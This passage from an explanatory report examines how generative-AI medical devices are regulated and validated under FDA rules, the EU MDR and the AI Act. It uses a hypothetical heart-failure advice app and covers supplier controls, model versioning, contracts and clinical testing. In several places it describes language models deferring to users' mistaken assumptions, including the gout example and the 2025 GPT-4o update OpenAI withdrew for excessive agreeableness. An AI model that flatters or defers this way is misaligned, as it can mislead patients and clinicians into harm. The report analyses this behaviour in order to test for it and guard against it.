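In Europe, a notified body has already certified an open-text device, Prof. Valmed, which answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment in ordinary language and gives references. It is certified in Class IIb, according to VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from the German technology association that advised the manufacturer. The heart-failure tool would probably need the same class.

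Prof. Valmed relies on retrieval. When a doctor asks a question, the software searches a database of validated medical sources, and the language model bases its answer on the results. Retrieval can reduce fabricated facts and citations, as *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* explains. It also lets the doctor check the sources.

Retrieval does less to correct a model's tendency to accept the user's assumptions. Suppose a patient has an infected knee, but the doctor thinks it is gout and types, "My patient has gout in the knee. Which drug should I use?" The search returns sources on gout, and the model writes an answer about gout drugs. Every reference could be genuine and every sentence about gout correct, but the answer would not tell the doctor that fluid from the joint should be tested first. This example is hypothetical, not a reported failure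 of Prof. Valmed, but it shows why checking citations would not be a sufficient test of such a tool.

The certificate shows that an open-text tool can pass a notified body's assessment when its users are professionals and its sources are controlled. VDE's announcement does not name the base model or give any test results, so it reveals little about how the manufacturer dealt with inherited dispositions. Such certified products also seem to be rare. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* describes the company's clinical documentation tool as only the second product based on a language model to receive a Class II certificate.

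### Has FDA authorised a generative AI device?

UpDoc's claim seems to contradict what others wrote in 2026. In June, the Congressional Research Service said that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The government spokesperson made a firmer statement in September, and MedTech Dive added that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. The MedTech Dive article quotes UpDoc's chief executive but does not mention the company's claim.

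Timing may explain the first statement. The Congressional Research Service published its report on 10 June, about two weeks before UpDoc's announcement, and the FDA documents on UpDoc available before then did not mention a language model.

The September statement is harder to explain. The most likely reason is that FDA's definition of a generative AI-enabled device may not cover one whose model only handles the conversation while fixed rules set the dose. Aidoc's CARE devices are a clearer case, since they use a foundation model but only flag findings from a list. FDA does not appear to have explained publicly how it classifies UpDoc, so the spokesperson may instead have overlooked it. MedTech Dive was more cautious in an August news brief, saying that most authorised AI devices do not use generative AI.

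Both sides can be right if they define a language-model device differently. FDA has cleared a device that, according to its manufacturer, contains a language model, but it has not authorised one whose generated text is the clinical output. The manufacturer of an open-text heart-failure tool would therefore have no American predicate or published FDA review to follow. This was apparently still true on 3 November, when Reuter reported that FDA was planning its policy on generative AI.

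Some companies are already preparing such devices. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing a tool that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, and FDA has given both tools breakthrough designation. Other products reach users without FDA authorisation. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give personalised wellness recommendations, and said that it did not need a premarket submission. FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, so American patients may use a device whose model generates the treatment before FDA has authorised any device of that kind.

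## Controlling a base model that another company supplies

Narrowing the base model's role limits the harm it can do, but the device manufacturer still has to account for the model as a purchased part. The rules for purchased parts predate foundation models and work well for a battery or a database, whose maker can state exactly what it should do. They work less well for a model that nobody can specify as completely.

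### The off-the-shelf software rule

When FDA compared foundation models to off-the-shelf software in 2024, it drew on *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, guidance that it first issued in 1999 and revised in 2023. The guidance covers generally available components, such as an operating system, whose life cycle the device manufacturer does not fully control but which it is still responsible for. In its 2024 briefing, FDA also noted that generative products may often rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often".

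The manufacturer has to document which version of the software it uses, why that version suits the device, how it tested the software, which bugs it knows of and how it will prevent the use of a wrong version. FDA expects more if a software failure could cause death or serious injury, as it probably could with the heart-failure tool. In that case, the manufacturer should also show that the supplier's development methods are sound, preferably by auditing the supplier, and that the manufacturer could maintain the software if the supplier stopped supporting it. FDA says the software may be unsuitable for the device if no audit is possible and a serious risk remains despite the manufacturer's safeguards.

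A small company will rarely be able to audit a leading model developer. A strict reading of the guidance could therefore rule out an open-text heart-failure tool that runs on a hosted model. FDA has not published a decision that applies the guidance this way. The manufacturer's best response is to reduce the remaining risk, for instance with the rules-decide design and connected scales, so that the missing audit matters less.

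### Purchasing controls

Since 2 February 2026, FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device manufacturers. Under its purchasing clauses, a manufacturer must:

- select suppliers against set criteria, with more scrutiny where the purchased product carries more risk
- write down the requirements that the product must meet, and verify that it meets them
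- obtain, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before any change that affects whether the product meets those requirements
- work out, when it learns of a change, whether the change affects the device

The notice agreement is useful only if the written requirements cover the properties that matter. A battery buyer can specify voltage, capacity and operating temperature, and an important change will usually affect at least one of these. Suppose the heart-failure manufacturer specifies response time, maximum output length and supported languages. A new model version that agrees with patients more often would still meet all three requirements, so the developer could truthfully report that nothing relevant had changed.

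The manufacturer could add a requirement about the model's behaviour, such as recommending a call in at least 98% of a fixed set of test conversations in which patients explain away their weight gain. Few developers would guarantee such a figure for one customer, but the manufacturer can still use it as an acceptance test for every version it receives.

Lenz also points out that under the QMSR, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. Lenz suggests that FDA may have to update the regulation. The problem is most obvious when the developer replaces the base model, because this doesn't start the manufacturer's design process, so nothing prompts anyone to test.

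### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, defines software of unknown provenance (SOUP) as software that its maker did not develop for use in a medical device, or whose development records are inadequate. A general foundation model meets the first criterion and, from the device manufacturer's point of view, usually the second.

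For all but the lowest-risk software, the manufacturer must state what it needs the software of unknown provenance (SOUP) to do and how well. It must record the SOUP's title, supplier and unique version identifier, consider how a failure could contribute to harm, and check the supplier's published list of known anomalies. It also needs a plan for upgrades, fixes and obsolescence.

The anomaly list is the part of the standard that fits foundation models worst. A database company can publish an entry such as "sorting fails on tables with more than a million rows", because everyone agrees on what correct sorting is. A model's tendency to accept a patient's explanation doesn't violate any specification, and the model's developer may not consider it a fault. The nearest equivalent is a system card, a report in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. It can be long and frank,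 but the developer chooses what to test and writes the card for general users.

When a manufacturer assigns a safety class under IEC 62304, it has to assume that the software will fail, and may then take account of safeguards outside the software. This suits foundation models rather well, because the manufacturer can add such safeguards without knowing anything about the developer's training data. For the heart-failure tool, the manufacturer has to assume that the model will at some point tell a patient who has gained two kilos to carry on as usual. It can add a separate rule that compares the scale readings and overrides that advice.

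### Three ways to obtain the model

The manufacturer's control over the model depends mostly on how it gets the model. The developer may host the model and offer it under a general name, which it later points to newer versions, or under the name of one fixed version. The manufacturer can also download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and run the model on its own computers.

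| | Hosted, moving name | Hosted, pinned version | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer can inspect | Inputs, outputs and whatever the developer publishes | The same, for one identified version | The weights and the model's internal activity as well, but rarely the training data |
| What it can freeze | Only its own layers | The model version, but usually not the developer's filters or serving software | The model and all the software that runs it |
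| What it can keep after retirement | Its own layers, test sets and records of past outputs | The same | The whole working model, subject to the licence |

A supplier can move a model name from one version to another. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's name "gpt-4o" pointed first to a version from May and later to one from August. This is convenient for a consumer app, which gets improvements without any work. For a medical device, using such a name makes it hard to meet IEC 62304's requirement to record a unique version.

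Pinning solves most of that problem, but it does not protect against faults in the systems that run the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three such faults had made some of its Claude models' answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for one model to servers with the wrong configuration. The model version had not changed, so a device pinned to it could have received the worse answers too.

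Only downloaded weights let the manufacturer freeze everything. It can record a checksum, a short code computed from the files, and use it years later to confirm that the files are unchanged. It can also rerun a disputed conversation on the same model after an injury. But the manufacturer must then provide the servers, security updates and filters that the developer would otherwise have supplied, and it can no longer call the developer when something goes wrong.

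The licence may also be an obstacle. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, grants no rights to companies based in the European Union, although people there may use products that include the models. A manufacturer in Berlin therefore could not build the heart-failure tool on Llama 4. Licences differ between models, so a manufacturer should check the licence before it trains anything.

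#### What happens at retirement

Companies publish different terms for retiring hosted models. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, generally kept a fully released version available for at least a year after launch. Preview versions can be withdrawn much sooner. In April 2025 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove its GPT-4.5 preview, and it removed the model less than five months after releasing it. A manufacturer should therefore not build a device on a preview. It should also keep a dated copy of the terms it relied on, because companies revise them.

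FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc after receiving the submission. At that pace, a manufacturer that needed a new clearance for the replacement model would run out of time even if it filed on the first day of the 60-day notice period.

The manufacturer also loses any further training it bought. If it adjusted version 4.1 with 5,000 sample conversations between nurses and patients, it still has the conversations when 4.1 is no longer available, but it has to repeat the training on 4.2. The same conversations may have a different effect on a model with different tendencies.

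A single setting may determine what the device does on the retirement date. Azure has let customers choose whether a deployment moves to a newer version automatically or stops working when its version expires. An automatic move keeps the heart-failure tool running, but on a model that nobody has tested for it. Stopping is safer because everyone will notice, but a patient who relies on the morning check still needs a substitute, and a fixed questionnaire stored in the app would be enough.

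Developers do not always delete a model when they retire it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This commitment does not give customers continuing access, but a manufacturer could ask for temporary access to an old version, for example to investigate an injury, and the developer would be able to provide it.

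### FDA's proposed master file

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA considered a way for developers to share model information with the agency without publishing it. FDA already keeps device master files, which suppliers submit in confidence and manufacturers can cite in their own submissions with the supplier's permission. Under the proposal, a company that develops or hosts models could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File.

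According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its supported uses, and its known limitations and failure modes. It could also include results on healthcare benchmarks and for patient subgroups, the developer's safety guardrails, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available. One file could support many devices, so manufacturers wouldn't each have to request and submit the same information.

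Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster quoted by MedTech Dive, compared the idea to FDA's practice with drugs. The maker of a gel capsule can give FDA its recipe in confidence, so FDA can assess a drug that uses the capsule without the drug company learning the recipe.

The comparison also shows a weakness of the proposal. A drug company can buy a capsule without knowing the recipe because it can specify how the capsule should dissolve and test a sample from each batch. The heart-failure manufacturer has no such short test for its base model. If the file recorded that the model often defers to confident users, FDA's reviewer would know this, but the manufacturer, which has to design the safeguards, might not. FDA could ask the manufacturer about it during review, but by then the design would be finished. It would be more useful if developers also gave manufacturers a summary of the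 failure modes, which are less commercially sensitive than the training data.

A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Covington notes that the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. The proposal is tentative, and FDA has not said whether the paper's ideas fit within its existing legal powers, although the master file programme already exists. Innolitics reports that FDA suggested using a master file for a foundation model as early as 2024, in minutes of a meeting about a planned submission.

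#### Why developers might not file

FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and asked the public what would make a voluntary file useful. There are several likely reasons for the limited incentive. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's sales. Details about training data could help competitors or people suing over copyright, even if FDA's confidentiality rules make a leak unlikely. A commitment about updates would restrict how the developer runs its main business. The developer would also need to revise the file for each new version, possibly several times a year.

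But a file could also attract customers. Innolitics thinks developers could stand out by publishing some of this information in their model cards, which would help manufacturers through FDA review. The prospect of more customers seems most likely to persuade smaller developers that specialise in healthcare, or cloud companies that already sell to hospitals. Large developers might follow if hospitals or manufacturers began to refuse models without a file.

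### Who should answer for the model

FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. One of the main disputes was over who should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want FDA to make technology companies responsible, arguing that the makers of the tools are best placed to evaluate them.

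The word "developers" in that headline can mislead. Device law already holds the maker of a clinical tool responsible as its manufacturer, so the providers are mainly asking to keep the burden off doctors and hospitals. Their demand would add a duty for the company behind the base model only if FDA extended "makers" to include that company.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected in a speech at Stanford that a federal anti-discrimination rule would make the clinician alone liable if an algorithm led to discrimination against a patient, Law360 reported. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA for risk-based standards under which vendors and developers would measure their tools after release. In an earlier consultation on monitoring, medical groups argued that manufacturers should be responsible for reporting, while device companies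 asked the FDA to use its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive.

Industry groups mostly oppose new duties. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the American device industry's lobby group, considers FDA's current powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants FDA to update its pathways. CTA, which represents technology companies, urged FDA to avoid burdensome mandates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommends in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that FDA evaluate performance on specific tasks under defined conditions of use. That approach would keep FDA's attention on the finished device and therefore on its manufacturer.

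Doctors, manufacturers and developers can do different things about a mistaken answer. A doctor can question an answer he or she sees, but nobody at the clinic sees the heart-failure tool's advice before the patient does. The manufacturer can test the finished tool and add safeguards. Only the developer can explain how it trained the base model or change that training. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University quoted by MedTech Dive, thinks vendors are responsible for supplying products that keep working, and hospitals for vetting them and using them responsibly, but says vendors do not always do their part.

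The case for holding the manufacturer responsible is strong, since it chose the model and the medical use. But in the United States, the model's developer owes it little information beyond what their contract requires. A manufacturer with a weak contract is therefore responsible for a component that it cannot examine or keep from changing. FDA's discussion paper does not solve this problem. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA is asking how to divide monitoring duties among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, so the agency may still address part of it.

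### What EU law obliges the developer to share

The AI Act goes further than American law here. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general-purpose AI model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own legal duties, subject to protection for trade secrets. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

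- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy
- the release date, distribution method, licence and relevant software versions
- the architecture, number of parameters, and format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them

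This duty does not apply to models under free and open-source licences, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. A manufacturer that downloads an exempt model may therefore have the weakest right to documentation, even though it may also have the most control over the model.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to complete a standard documentation form and to answer a downstream company's request for further information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. They also agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years, which could help a manufacturer investigate an injury after the model is no longer available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta declined.

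#### Article 25 and the supply contract

Article 25 determines who counts as the provider, the party responsible for a high-risk AI system. A company becomes the provider if it gives a general system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A manufacturer also becomes the provider if it sells a product under its own name with a high-risk AI system as a safety component. The heart-failure manufacturer is the provider under any interpretation, because it develops the tool and markets it under its own name.

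Article 25(4) is more useful. It requires the provider and any company that supplies components for the system to set out in a written agreement the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A manufacturer could therefore argue that even the developer of a downloadable model must make such an agreement with it, though it is unclear how that would work when thousands of strangers download the same files.

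The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules, so it should not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the manufacturer can cite it in negotiations but cannot insist that the supplier follow it.

A manufacturer that trains a general-purpose model further can become the provider of a new one, with a model developer's duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the indicative threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training on a few thousand sample conversations would use a tiny fraction of that.

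From 9 December 2026, EU countries must also apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim against the component's maker as well as the product's manufacturer. A patient harmed by the heart-failure tool might therefore have a claim against the model developer, but only if a court found that the model itself was defective. A general model that behaves as its developer described may not be defective.

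### Whether the documents would reveal a disposition

In the earlier example, a patient blames her weight gain on a salty meal. Nothing on the Annex XII list would require the developer to report that its model tends to accept such explanations. The general duty to explain the model's limitations might cover this tendency, but a developer could meet that duty with a sentence such as "the model may make mistakes".

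Regulators receive more relevant information. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists model propensities among the possible sources of those risks. Its examples include a tendency to hallucinate, discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intentions. Signatories report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office, but downstream companies have no general right to the full reports. The assessments also concern large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons, so a model's tendency to agree with heart patients would probably not appear in them.

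System cards are often more informative. Some developers test how readily a model gives in to a mistaken user and publish the results. A manufacturer should read these results because a poor score shows where to look first. A good score is weaker evidence because it is an average over the developer's own test conversations, which may include no patients, and it describes the model before the manufacturer has added its instructions and documents.

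The developer may not know about the disposition either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not included a specific test for this tendency. A complete master file written in good faith that week would therefore have omitted the problem.

### Contract terms for the heart-failure tool

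The manufacturer has to secure by contract much of what the law doesn't yet give it. Hall Render recommends that companies review their terms on transparency, versions, audit rights, update notices, service levels, incidents and contingency plans. For the heart-failure tool, the most important terms would be these:

| Term | What the manufacturer needs | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Written permission to use the model for patient advice, with suitable terms for health data | Choose another model |
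| Fixed version | One named version, with no automatic upgrade | Run downloaded weights |
| Notice of other changes | Warning before changes to filters or serving software that could alter replies | Run a fixed set of test conversations every day |
| Retirement | Twelve months' notice, and a period in which old and new versions both run | Keep a tested second model ready |
| Information | Known failure modes, results of tests for deference to users, and a contact who answers questions | Test more widely and assume the worst where evidence is missing |
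| Incidents | Prompt warning of faults found elsewhere, and help with investigations within days | Keep full records of inputs and outputs |
| Regulators | Permission to cite any master file, and answers to questions from FDA or the notified body | Limit the model's role so that less depends on its internals |

The twelve months come from a rough calculation. Suppose the manufacturer needs 60 days to test a replacement, FDA takes 85 days as it did with UpDoc, and the release takes another 30. That makes 175 days if everything goes well. A failed test or a request from FDA for more data could easily double it.

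The contract's incident term has to require a quick response from the developer because the manufacturer has its own reporting deadlines. In the United States, the manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. In the EU, it has 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for a death. If the developer took six weeks to reply, the manufacturer would find it hard to give a useful explanation by any of these deadlines.

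A start-up that buys a hosted model on standard terms will not get all of these protections. It could buy through a cloud company that already has healthcare contracts, or join other manufacturers in asking for the same terms. If it can negotiate only two points, it should choose a fixed model version and notice before that version is retired, because it can make up for missing information with more testing only if the model stays the same long enough to test.

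## Validating the finished device clinically

Once the manufacturer fixes the base model's version, it can test the finished device and expect patients to use the same device it tested. It is less settled how much testing regulators will want. FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app without any clinical tests, whereas Aidoc tested its CT software on 280 scans for each finding.

### What regulators accept today

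Besides validation, FDA generally expects verification, which shows that the software meets its written specification. For AI devices, the main validation evidence is usually a performance test on new cases. Under FDA's 2024 definition, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, test data are "never shown to the algorithm during training". In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA also asked manufacturers to report performance for relevant groups of patients.

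The outside experts at FDA's November 2024 meeting on generative AI also asked for evidence of how consistently a device repeats its answers, how often it makes errors or invents facts, how serious the errors are, and how it performs in stress tests. They accepted that a manufacturer using another company's model might struggle to supply this evidence. Covington infers from the August 2026 discussion paper that FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative devices.

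Article 61 of the EU MDR (*Clinical Evaluation and Clinical Investigations*, 2017) requires the manufacturer to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence its device needs. The manufacturer may rely on published studies of another device only if it shows that the two are equivalent, which would be hard for a chat tool with a different base model or different instructions. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation (a study in people), but most Class IIb devices do not automatically need one. If a notified body put the heart-failure tool in Class III, a study would be almost unavoidable.

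Article 61 also lets a manufacturer rely on non-clinical tests alone if it can justify this. The heart-failure manufacturer would have a weak justification, because its tool works only if patients understand the advice and act on it. The European Commission's proposed amendments to the MDR would ease some clinical data requirements, but Donawa Lifescience's *Proposed MDR Amendments and Clinical Data Requirements* (2026) warns that serious problems would remain for smaller manufacturers.

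For software, MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR)/Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) divides the evidence into three parts:

- Valid clinical association is the link between the software's output and the patient's condition. The heart-failure manufacturer has to show that rapid weight gain and breathlessness really do point to fluid building up. It could cite guidelines and published research.
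- Technical performance is the ability to produce the intended output from the input accurately and reliably. If a patient types "82 this morning, bit puffed", the tool should record both the weight and the symptom.
- Clinical performance is the ability to give clinically relevant results in the intended patients and users. The tool should direct real patients to the right level of care.

The first part would still hold after a change of base model, since heart failure stays the same, but the manufacturer would have to check the other two again. An open-text tool complicates even the first part, because if it warns a patient about ibuprofen, that warning is also a clinical output and needs its own support.

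How much a manufacturer has to prove depends on the benefit it claims. The MDCG accepts that software may benefit patients just by providing accurate medical information. A manufacturer can test the advice itself if it claims to direct patients to the right care, but it has to measure hospital admissions if it claims to prevent them.

### The exam FDA proposed in August 2026

Manufacturers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, according to FDA's discussion paper, generative devices may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for this to be practical. FDA suggested borrowing from how medicine assesses doctors, who pass exams and work under supervision but are not tested on every possible patient. A device would first go through benchmarking, a large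 set of non-clinical tests, and then clinical confirmation under real or realistic conditions.

Innolitics lists ten benchmarking elements. A manufacturer would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the heart-failure tool.

| Area | Element | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | The patient mentions breathlessness only in her fourth message |
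| Safety | Staying within scope | She keeps asking for an extra water tablet |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Her typed weight and her scales disagree |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | She has started taking ibuprofen |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | She reports a gain but says nothing about her breathing |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with quantities | She gives her weight in pounds |
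| Clinical proficiency | Communication | She reads poorly and must still understand "call today" |
| Generalisability | Robustness | She sends the same report in ten different wordings |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | She writes in dialect or in her second language |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting safely | The tool tries to book an appointment and the booking fails |

The last element applies only to devices that carry out several steps or use other software. In Innolitics's account, none of the ten elements deals specifically with agreeing with a mistaken user. The first comes closest because it includes resistance to reassuring patients too readily, and the second covers emotional manipulation. A manufacturer could complete all ten without including many patients who explain away their weight gain.

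For clinical confirmation, FDA described five methods, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

| Method | How it works | Weakness for a chat tool |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes inputs from past patients | The patient's next message answered somebody else |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs alongside real care, but nobody uses its output | It cannot hold a conversation unseen |
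| Standardised patients | Trained actors play set cases | Actors may explain symptoms more clearly than patients do |
| Clinician adjudication | Independent clinicians judge real cases and the device's output | They see only what reached the transcript |
| Prospective study | Patients use the device and researchers follow them, sometimes in a randomised trial | It takes longest, and the base model may change meanwhile |

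Giese (2026) argues in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device...* that the first two methods won't work for interactive devices, because each reply affects what the user says next. This is convincing for a therapy session. The heart-failure tool's conversations are much shorter, so testing it on old messages could still show whether it records symptoms correctly and whether its first reply is sensible.

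FDA has also not decided what a device should be measured against. The options it raised include a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care and "a median clinician in practice", according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that FDA asked whether the comparison should sometimes be the care a patient would get without the device. The choice could decide the result, because the heart-failure tool might do worse than a nurse on the phone but much better than a patient deciding alone.

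Sample sizes are also unresolved. Covington notes that FDA did not say how much testing it would expect at each position on its risk grid. FDA states that the paper does not set out the evidence it expects in submissions, so a manufacturer still has to discuss its plan with the agency.

### Why FDA would test the whole device

Under FDA's approach, the manufacturer would test the device as patients or doctors will use it. Results for the base model alone would not be enough. The main reason, given by Wilson Sonsini, is that instructions, retrieved documents, filters, workflow and the interface all affect performance. Even if the base model passed every medical exam, the device could still be unsafe if the phone's screen cut off the sentence "go to hospital". A mediocre model might be safe if it only recorded weights for a set of fixed rules.

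However, a good overall result doesn't show which part of the device produced it. Suppose the heart-failure tool has the separate rule described earlier, which overrides "carry on as usual" when the connected scales show a two-kilo gain. In conversations where patients explain the gain away, the model is right 70% of the time and the rule corrects the other 30%, so the finished device scores 100%. Then a patient's scales lose their connection and she starts typing her weight instead. If the rule reads only the scales, the device will give the wrong advice in three in ten of these conversations, a risk that doesn't appear anywhere in the validation file.

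The manufacturer should run the same tests twice, once on the finished device and once with its safeguards switched off. The first result is the evidence for the device. Comparing it with the second shows how much the device depends on its safeguards, and how much the base model's tendencies would matter if one of them failed.

### Limbic's trial of AI therapy

Limbic makes the AI therapist in FDA's TEMPO pilot. Its researchers have published one of the most thorough evaluations of a generative clinical tool so far, in Nature Medicine in March 2026. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, randomly assigned 227 people to a live, unscripted session with one of three kinds of therapist:

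- a general language model alone (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3)
- one of the same models inside Limbic's "cognitive layer"
- a licensed human therapist trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT)

Before the model replies, the layer screens the patient's message for risk, estimates the patient's state of mind and writes detailed instructions for the model. It then checks whether the draft reply is safe and follows those instructions. Messages that suggest a patient is at risk go to a human instead.

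The participants reported problems such as low mood or worry, but none reported being at risk of self-harm. According to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, the researchers preregistered the trial, used six human therapists and ran every session by text. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymous transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how well a therapist delivers CBT.

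Giese reports that sessions with the layer averaged 4.5 on the scale, compared with 3.2 for the models alone. They also scored higher than the human therapists' sessions, and about three-quarters of them passed a level that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. The clinicians preferred the models with the layer to the models alone 83% of the time. However, the participants' own ratings of the AI and human sessions did not differ significantly.

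The trial measured how good the therapy looked in transcripts, which, as Giese points out, does not show whether patients got better. Each participant had only one session, and the comparison with humans depends on six people who had to work by text. These limits matter less for the comparison between layered and bare models, which worked under the same conditions, so the layer's advantage is the trial's most reliable result.

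#### What it shows about the base model

The bare models differed in quality, but they scored about the same with the layer around them. This suggests that a well-built layer can make average performance depend much less on the base model, which is useful to a manufacturer that does not control that model. Giese thinks such results could help support a PCCP.

The base model may still matter. An even split of participants among the nine options (four bare models, four layered models and the human therapists) would have given each about 25 sessions, too few to reveal a rare behaviour. Two models can also have the same average score but fail with different patients. Some of the layer's checks run on adapted versions of Llama 3, so the safeguards may have inherited dispositions from that model too.

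The researchers tested these checks separately, but the results are hard to interpret. The part that detects risk of suicide or harm to others scored an F1 of 0.69. F1 combines recall, the share of risky messages the software catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector with 69% recall and 69% precision would have an F1 score of 0.69 and miss nearly a third of the risky messages. One with 90% recall and 56% precision would have the same F1 score and miss only a tenth, but it would raise many more false alarms. The second is usually better for a safety check, but F1 alone cannot distinguish them. Giese adds that the datasets appear to include cases the company used for tuning, which could inflate the scores.

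Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its existing app. Among service users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure. But the comparison was not randomised. The layer is active mostly in structured therapy sessions, and people who complete more of those may be more motivated or less ill to begin with.

The trial would not be enough to validate Unpacked, the product in the TEMPO pilot, under FDA's proposed standard. The trial used text, but Unpacked treats Medicare patients with depression over the phone. Speech recognition can mishear "I can't go on", and an older patient may pause so long that the software starts talking. The public record does not show what other evidence Limbic gave FDA.

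### Contaminated tests

A language model's training data may include a published test. This is called benchmark contamination, and it means the model's score partly measures memorization. Suppose the training data included 120 of 200 public questions on heart failure, and the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 75% of the rest. Its overall score is 87% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75%), but a manufacturer should expect a score closer to 75% on new questions.

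According to Innolitics, FDA named contamination, saturation and poor resemblance to real patients as problems with public benchmarks. A benchmark is contaminated if its data were used to train the model being tested, and saturated if most models score too high on it to be distinguished. Contamination is a particular problem for a manufacturer that buys its base model, because FDA's definition of test data excludes any data used to train the algorithm, and the manufacturer usually cannot check what the developer used.

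Manufacturers should write new test cases after the model's training data end and keep them private. Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* similarly advises manufacturers to include test data that the foundation model has not trained on. If the model is hosted, running the test sends every case to the developer's computers, so the contract should forbid the developer to train on the cases. Otherwise, the next version may be tested on cases it was trained on.

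Manufacturers can also spoil a test by reusing it. If the heart-failure team rewrites its instructions after every failure and reruns the same 400 cases, it will eventually pass those cases without necessarily improving on others. The team needs a final set of cases that it uses only once. FDA has asked whether independent bodies could hold such sets. This would be a better safeguard, although a manufacturer would learn less from a failure if it could not read the cases.

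### Variable answers

A generative device can answer the same message differently, so one run per case isn't enough. Suppose two versions of the heart-failure tool are each run ten times on each of 100 cases, and each is wrong in 10% of runs. The first version is wrong every time on the same ten cases, while the second is wrong once on every case. The manufacturer can look for the first version's specific weakness and perhaps fix it, but the second version could fail any patient at any time. A report that gave only the overall error rate would hide this difference.

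Manufacturers can reduce this variation. Most models have a temperature setting, which controls how often they choose a less likely piece of text, and some let the user fix the seed, the starting number for the random choices. Innolitics recommends using both to make a device as predictable as possible. But a predictable device can still give wrong answers, and a patient who writes "puffed" instead of "breathless" may still get different advice. The manufacturer needs to test the device with both repeated and varied wording, using the same settings that patients will get.

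### Language models as graders

Running each of 400 cases ten times produces 4,000 conversations, and a clinician who spent five minutes on each would need more than 330 hours to grade them all. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes the choice between benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by models as a trade-off among rigour, practicality and scale. Many manufacturers will want to use a second language model for most of the grading.

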